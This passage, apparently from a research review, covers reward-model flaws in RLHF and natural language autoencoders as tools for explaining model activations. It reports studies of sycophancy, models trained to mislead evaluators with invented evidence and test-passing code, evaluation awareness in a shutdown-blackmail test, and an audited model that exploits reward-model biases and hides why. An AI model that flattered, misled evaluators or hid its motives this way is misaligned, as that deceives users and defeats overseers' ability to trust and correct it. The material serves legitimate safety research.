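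Raters may also reward sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. They estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user had one of the strongest effects, but no feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

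They also tested the reward model behind the chatbot Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The false answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used another reward model to help pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

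Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when a model trains on such rewards. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program. The table shows how often they approved answers, and how often they approved wrong ones, before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
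|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, people's judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more correct than before. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators thought to run. The programming reward only imitated human judgement, because there were too few human ratings to train a reward model. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved and misled evaluators far less often. The problem therefore came from the reference rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Rewarding answers that evaluators would believe favours the behaviour of Christiano and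 colleagues' human simulator.

### Newer evidence on sycophancy

Later work suggests that human preferences are a smaller cause of sycophancy than many researchers assumed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values in five countries.

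Many of these choices were reasonable because the user was right. The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. For mistaken claims about moral and personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. The choice of raters, questions and instructions may therefore matter more than any general human preference for flattery.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models. After instruction tuning, when a model learns from example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently. The example answers could also have reflected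 the preferences of the people who chose them.

A slight bias can still have a large effect under strong training. Suppose raters choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time when the user is wrong, which gives a gap of 0.20. If β is 5, a model that originally agreed half the time would agree 73% of the time after training, while one that originally agreed 1% of the time would agree less than 3% of the time. This fits Shapira and colleagues' result that the increase depends both on the reward and on how evenly the model was originally split between agreeing and disagreeing.

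### What a benchmark score measures

Reward model benchmarks contain pairs of answers, with a label marking the better answer in each pair. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer labeled better. This measure is only as reliable as the labels, and Land's audit found that a leading reward model had matched most of the wrong labels.

Even with perfect labels, a reward model's accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a model trained on its scores will perform. A reward model could rank 99 answers correctly but give its highest score to the hundredth, which is the worst. It would get 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong, so its accuracy would be 98%, but a model trained hard enough on its scores would learn to give the worst answer. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes measures that weight mistakes by the harm they do in training. These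 usually predict the trained model's performance better than accuracy does, though sometimes only weakly.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps. If the gap between A and B were 0.0085 instead of 0.85, accuracy would be the same, but training with a β of 3 would raise A's share only from 50% to 50.6%. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores varied little led to slower improvement than less accurate ones. The paper also notes that benchmark answers may differ from those the model in training would write, so high accuracy on the benchmark may not carry over to that model's answers.

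Wu swapped some of the preference labels in HH-RLHF before training reward models on them, and showed that accuracy can understate the damage. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. Swapping about 16% halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers in the smaller of two reward models, and swapping about 33% halved it in the larger.

*R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models with similar scores on three benchmarks. A language model trained with one of them kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests, but it got much worse on them when trained with the other, even as its reward rose. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy was a good guide for best-of-N, where the reward model only picks among existing answers. It describes high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for RLHF. It also matters whose preferences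 the benchmark represents. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that testing reward models on individual preferences predicted later results much better than other benchmarks did.

### Experts, rubrics and checkable outcomes

Experts can correct a crowd's factual mistakes, but someone has to decide who counts as an expert, and a doctor's medical knowledge doesn't make their taste in prose more authoritative than a patient's. Experts also need time. The programming evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study were experienced with the language, but they accepted nearly half of the wrong programs the model wrote after its training.

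A written rubric replaces the overall choice with a list of criteria. In the form that *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) uses to train models that give feedback on essays, a language model judges each criterion and the reward is

(sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

Suppose a rubric for medical answers gives 3 points for the right dose, 2 for a warning about side effects and 1 for plain language. An answer that meets only the first criterion gets 3 of the 6 points, the same as an answer with the wrong dose that meets the other two. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed points with estimates of how strongly each criterion distinguishes better answers from worse ones. This raised the average score on four sets of tasks by 1.7 points over a standard method. But these estimates can't show that the right dose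 matters more than plain language if the rubric has no criterion for the dose.

People still have to write or check the criteria. *RUBAS* (2026) found that a rubric revised by people was generally stricter than versions written by models, which suggests people mainly corrected criteria that were too lenient or vague. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on criteria written by experts, about seven per prompt, and its average score on 81 other prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The same kind of rubric supplied both the training reward and the final score, so the result can't show whether the answers improved in ways the criteria left out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this danger overfitting to a brittle rubric.

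Well-meant criteria can also reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an LLM judge favour agreement. A small model trained with rubrics that emphasised these values showed 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than one trained with rubrics that played them down. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

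With checkable outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests, no rater has to judge each answer, but people still decide what to check. Wen and colleagues judged programs by about 34 tests each and answers to reading questions by an answer key. Both the tests and the key came from people working without a time limit. If a program passes every test and still fails in use, the tests were incomplete. Training on checkable rewards also doesn't prevent faults that the rewards don't measure. In one of Yang and colleagues' models, agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a final stage of such training.

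### Help for raters

Developers can also keep human raters and help them. Wen and colleagues list several ways to do this: breaking a task into parts, generating test cases, having a model criticise the answer, and having two models debate it. They note that few researchers have tested such help on subtle, misleading errors, which raters most need help finding.

A model's help may itself mislead annotators. Palta and colleagues, who found that a model's arguments changed people's ratings, first ran a small trial to choose which model would write them. Four annotators picked the arguments that best explained the rating and were the most believable, and GPT-4o won. This method suited a study of persuasion, but a developer who used it to choose a critic might get one that is equally convincing when it is wrong.

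A fair trial would have raters judge the same kinds of answers with and without help, and would include wrong answers from models trained on human approval. It should count correct answers that raters reject as well as wrong ones they accept, because a critic that objects to everything would catch every error. Such a trial needs an answer key, so it can show whether help improves judgements of fact but not judgements of taste.

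## Whether tests without human labels agree with each other

Because raters can approve wrong explanations, many researchers prefer tests that compare an explanation with the model itself. Researchers have run several of these tests on the same kind of explanation, an ordinary-language description of a single activation, and the results differ widely. If the tests all measured the same quality, an explanation that did well on one would usually do well on the others.

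### Turning an activation into words and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that Anthropic released in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses three copies of a language model:

1. The target model, which stays unchanged, processes a text. The researchers record its activation at one token and one layer, usually past the middle of the network.
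2. A second copy, the verbalizer, receives that activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs describing it.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and estimates the original activation from it.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate estimates, and adjusts the reconstructor to estimate more accurately.

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

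1 − (average squared error of the estimates ÷ average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

If always guessing the average activation gives a squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's estimates give 0.15, the score is 1 − (0.15 ÷ 0.50), or 0.70. Guessing the average would score 0, and perfect estimates would score 1.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that nobody can check a description of an activation directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. The explainers that Li and colleagues trained needed a reference description for every feature, whereas a natural language autoencoder uses the recorded activation as the reference.

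An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first train it on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. They accept that this introduces unknown biases. Training on the summaries alone brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a description is readable or true.

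Some descriptions do pass a test by intervention. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description of its activation at that point mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

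### False claims in descriptions that score well

The same description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many such inventions. The descriptions got general themes right more often than details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for other developers' models, using a language model as the judge. To measure usefulness, they gave the judge only the description and had it answer questions about the source text or pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates. To measure accuracy, they also gave it the source text and had it mark each assertion in the description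 as supported, contradicted or unsupported.

| Target model | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation picked | Assertions unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can be useful even if it is mostly false, because a wrong detail may still point to the right kind of text. One source text gave the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart. The description contained several invented names, such as Kristopher Ellis, but a reader could tell that the text was about somebody's real name.

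The last column counts claims that the source text doesn't support. Some of these may still be right about the activation, because a model may represent something that the text only suggests. Lek and colleagues partly allowed for this by counting reasonable inferences as supported and leaving out predictions and claims about hidden calculations. A name that isn't in the text could still be one the model considered, but such cases seem unlikely to explain three quarters of all assertions.

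They also trained new NLAs for three models with Anthropic's method and checked them during training. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful, but unsupported claims and writing faults became more common. An index that combined the two problems had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 with the reconstruction score. A developer who watched only that score would have missed a growing problem. The correlation doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes more false claims, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who studied NLAs for Claude models, found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They had expected it to fall, because deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones.

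### Which claims the reconstruction depends on

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) changes one claim at a time in a description to a false one, for example by swapping one name for another, and checks whether the reconstruction gets worse. If it doesn't, the score didn't reward the verbalizer for getting that claim right.

On web text, the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had a reconstruction score of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions. This is a lower bound, because in a control, a similar procedure detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main test missed specific claims at the same rate, the true figure would still be about 7%. Paraphrasing the descriptions hardly affected the score, but hiding their content words ruined it, so the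 score seems to reflect the general subject of the text.

Dingeto studied small models trained on artificial stories, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbalizer and the reconstructor developed private codes, which were false statements that the reconstructor relied on. To confirm this, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained with that verbalizer. Where there were codes, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, but the reconstruction still depended on true claims.

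Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude NLAs by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which they took as a sign of little hidden information. But those changes preserve meaning, so the test could miss a code made of false statements. If the reconstructor could infer something about the rest of the text from an invented king's name, the name would still be there after translation. Replacing the reconstructor with an independent one would be a better check. However, codes in small artificial models don't prove that large NLAs have them.

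One of two proposed remedies, from Lek and colleagues, changes the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. A description that rules out up and down is informative, but it doesn't improve a single best guess, because left and right average to zero. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. Knowing that the direction is horizontal now helps, so the verbalizer is rewarded for saying so. Across the three models, the share of assertions that the text contradicted or didn't support fell from 78–84% to 61–73%, with similar usefulness on average.

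Dingeto instead trains the target model so that simple classifiers, called probes, can read chosen facts from its activations. A probe can then check what the verbalizer claims about those facts. On a small language model, Pythia-160M, the probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the special training. When an adversary edited descriptions to include false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe on the ordinary model fell to chance, but the probe on the specially trained model still got 95% right. The method covers only facts chosen in advance, and it shows what an activation stores, which the model may not use.

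### Measuring a belief that nobody can observe

Checking a description against the source text can test claims about the text, but it can't settle whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this belief evaluation awareness. It matters because a model might behave better during a test than in ordinary use. In one safety test, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that it could blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but the NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

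To measure this more widely, they took descriptions at 50 random points in each of the model's responses. A language model graded each description, and a response counted as aware if any of the 50 indicated a test. They then changed conditions that should raise or lower the model's belief:

- **Tests and real use.** Awareness should be more common in tests. It was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic gives rates of 26% for a popular set of coding problems, 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.
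- **Steering.** The researchers added a direction to the model's activations that they had derived from prompts announcing a test. Measured awareness rose on all six evaluations that they tried, and it fell when they subtracted the direction.
- **More realistic prompts.** They had Claude rewrite test questions to look like ordinary requests. A chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just run an experiment. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all 11 evaluations, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

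The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out this kind of reasoning in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) for traits such as anxiety, which have no direct measurement that can serve as the standard. Researchers can instead use a theory of the trait to predict how scores should differ between groups or change under certain conditions, then check those predictions. A successful prediction supports both the test and the theory. If a prediction fails, the problem might be in the test, the theory or the experiment.

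All three results went in the predicted direction, but the NLA could have produced them by measuring something simpler. Test questions look different from ordinary messages, and the rewriting made them look less different, so the NLA may be detecting the style of the text rather than what the model concluded from it. Steering avoids this objection because the prompt stays the same, but adding a "test" direction to the activations would probably put the idea of a test into the descriptions even if it left the model's beliefs unchanged. Real conversations that resemble tests are a useful further comparison, so the researchers included real traffic flagged for harmful requests. Measured awareness was low there too. Two of 50 coding sessions at Anthropic did count as showing awareness, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

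Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend comparing the percentages between conditions and not reading them as the model's degree of belief, because the percentages can be too high or too low. If each description had only a 0.1% chance of being a false alarm, about 5% of responses with 50 descriptions would contain at least one false alarm. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because 50 points were too few to cover a long response.

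### Predicting what a prompt edit will do

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether NLAs and similar tools help someone predict a model's behaviour. All four researchers had worked on at least one of the tools. Their system, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in ordinary use and finds its causes by experiment.

In one case, a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script contained this function:

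`randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min`

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers' system renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. With the names "upper" and "lower", it appeared about 57% of the time. Removing all the surrounding code made no real difference, which ruled out that code as the cause. Gemma had evidently relied on what the names suggest instead of following the arithmetic.

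CHIVE finds such cases in four steps:

1. It collects 30 responses from the target model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks through the responses for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes/no question that detects it.
3. The same model acts as an investigator. It edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new responses each time, and another model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
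4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effects of the edits as the reference, because many of the investigator's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out cases in between. For example, renaming the parameters changed the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the investigator had thought those edits worth trying.

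A second AI model then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could always read the original conversation, and in some conditions it could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations: an NLA, a sparse autoencoder with descriptions of its features, or an activation oracle, which is a model that answers questions about activations. Each true claim was paired with a false one, and the table shows how often the second model rated the true claim as more likely, where guessing would give 0.5.

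| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, for a target model that reasoned before answering, and with different numbers of tool calls. It also held after another model, Claude Fable 5, spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools.

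Lek and colleagues tested four NLAs, including the one for Gemma-3-27B used in this experiment. Its descriptions let their judge pick the right continuation 98% of the time but didn't help the predictor here. The two results are compatible because Lek and colleagues' judge had only the description, so anything it conveyed about the text was useful. Karvonen and colleagues' predictor already had the text, and the descriptions mostly repeated what it could read there.

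The NLA's descriptions also rarely connected cause and effect. Among 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, they stated that the edited detail caused it in only 3. The predictor had to infer connections from which ideas appeared near each other, and the lack of a stated connection made it more likely to predict that the edit would have no effect. In the analysis of Opus 4.8's answers, the NLA lowered accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%.

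In another case, Gemma had to look up a Twitch streamer's goals, but the user had not named anyone. It chose "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor inferred that Gemma had recalled a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference, but changing it eliminated the behaviour. The descriptions may have been right that the model represented "xqc" as a famous streamer, but the predictor needed information about where the name had come from.

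Karvonen and colleagues point out that doing well on their test isn't useful in itself, since anyone with access to the model could try the edit. They offer the test as practice for questions that no edit can answer, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced a model's answer. They didn't let the predictors change the model, because that would have amounted to running the experiment. Some effects may be impossible to predict without making the edit, so nobody knows how high a perfect tool could score.

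The study also conflicts with earlier evidence on models' own explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that such explanations helped other models predict answers to similar questions. In CHIVE's cases, explanations from two target models did not help any of five predictors. After the target models were trained on the investigator's explanations, their own explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because the explanations confidently described specific effects and were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that different tasks explain the conflict. The earlier study mostly used classification decisions about structured cases, while theirs used odd behaviour in long, open-ended conversations.

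### Why the same tools help in auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers deliberately give a model a hidden fault and see whether an auditor can find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. It had then learned to exploit 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide why it did so. The auditor, an AI agent, had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in reward models.

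Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. The NLA's training text did not include the invented documents, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the faulty model and so had learned about them indirectly. Explanations from an NLA for a later layer never mentioned reward models. An NLA also gave no benefit to an auditor who could search the documents that contained the fake paper.

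Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to where the cause lies. The model puts chocolate in an omelette recipe because of something it learned in training, and the user's request doesn't mention reward models, so "reward model bias" stands out if it appears in a description of the activations. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually a detail in the prompt, such as the word "max". The descriptions mention that detail along with many others, and nothing marks it as the cause.

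| | Auditing game | CHIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the behaviour | Researchers trained it into the model | It occurred in ordinary use |
| Typical cause | Something absent from the prompt | A detail of the prompt |
| What the tool must reveal | An unexpected idea | Which of several visible details matters |
| Result for NLAs | More successful audits | No better predictions |

This account fits the evidence, but the two experiments also differed in the target model, the auditor and the measure of success, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the cause's location. A researcher could test that effect by training a model to react oddly to a word in the prompt and seeing whether the tools' advantage disappears. The planted faults may also be unusually easy to find. Karvonen and colleagues cite evidence that the results of such games depend heavily on how researchers trained the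 model.

Alternatively, the tools may be good for suggesting explanations but bad for choosing between them. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases, Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The NLA's output suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had been left in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older models a description of each of four such cases, without access to activations, and asked for the five most likely causes. In every case, the cause that the NLA had revealed was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. A capable model can therefore often guess the cause of a single puzzling behaviour without an NLA. An NLA may be more useful for searching thousands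 of conversations for something nobody thought to ask about.

### Explanations of untrained networks

Agreement between two tests is weak evidence if both would also accept an explanation of a model that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis that did not correct for its thousands of comparisons found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

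The paper lists many similar results for neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing that an explanation could correctly describe. Highlights on images can look just as sensible after researchers randomize the weights. Sparse autoencoders find features in random networks that appear meaningful, and some methods find algorithms that these networks seem to carry out.

One of the paper's own experiments used BERT and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. For each layer, the researchers trained a probe to predict from the activations whether a sentence was positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing. But probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights also did well, and no layer of the trained model was significantly better. A random network transforms its input but still preserves information about which words were in it, so a probe can learn that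 sentences containing "terrible" tend to be negative. The probe's accuracy then reflects what is in the text rather than what BERT has learned about it.

The remedy is to compare every result with results from random networks:

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

If 4 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 5 ÷ 101, or about 0.05. Randomizing only one part of the network tests whether that part matters, and comparing the trained network with a half-trained copy shows when the model acquired something.

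Karvonen and colleagues' condition without tools has a similar purpose. High scores are harder to interpret on the NLA tests that lack such a comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all their tests of how informative the descriptions are. A researcher could also train an NLA on a target model with random weights. If its descriptions still identified coding problems as a test, that would suggest that the text alone is enough to identify them as one, whatever a trained model represents about them.

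*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network "a low bar". More fundamentally, it argues that the available evidence often fits several incompatible explanations equally well. Large networks tend to contain several routes to the same output, the redundancy that Golimblevskaia and colleagues blamed for their low scores. An explanation based on any one route can pass a test that checks only whether that route is sufficient to produce the output. More varied interventions, such as disabling several routes together, can rule out some explanations. When several still fit, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

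The paper accepts that a network may carry out one particular algorithm, in which case there is still a right answer, even if it is hard to find. But it argues that a researcher could know that answer only if the evidence singled out that algorithm. The paper also considers preferring simpler explanations, which can narrow the choice, but many incompatible explanations may be equally simple.

### Where human judgement returns

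*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that there is "no single 'correct' explanation of a neural network", because the right kind of description depends on its purpose. Once researchers have chosen the questions an explanation must answer, the form it may take and the way to measure errors, there is a fact about which explanation does best. But the paper acknowledges that researchers could choose a test that favours the explanation they prefer, and it recommends only that they report their choices.

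CHIVE's reference labels come from experiments, but people decided which behaviour was interesting enough to investigate. Karvonen and colleagues say this step took the most manual work. Their first instructions produced dull and repetitive cases, so they reviewed the results and revised the instructions many times. They also removed claims whose causes seemed too vague, though the tools gave no help even with those claims included.

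Language models do most of the grading, and people check some of their grades. For evaluation awareness, two members of Fraser-Taliente's team graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them. Like raw agreement between annotators, that figure could be high by chance if few of the descriptions showed signs of awareness. Separate agreement rates for descriptions with and without those signs would be more informative, as would grades from people who had not designed the grader.

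In the auditing game, the same team graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the automatic grader's instructions until its grades matched theirs, so agreement on those reports is no evidence that the grader works on new ones. The team had also added a rule giving credit for evidence from inside the model, because an earlier grader had undervalued it. This was reasonable for a test of tools that read activations, but it affected who won. The grader does not seem to have been too lenient overall, since it accepted less than 3% of reports from auditors without an NLA.

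Lek and colleagues relied on automatic judgements throughout and list this as a limitation. Their judge had to quote the passage that supported or contradicted a claim, which makes its mistakes easier to find. But VariErr's annotators often disagreed on the same task of deciding whether a text reasonably implies a claim. The figure of 76% could change if the judge applied a looser standard for what counts as implied.

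These human labels require easier judgments than rating explanations directly. Almost anyone can tell whether a description mentions a test. But there are few labels, and the grader built on them may judge thousands of cases. If two researchers share a misunderstanding about what counts as awareness, the grader can repeat it in every case.
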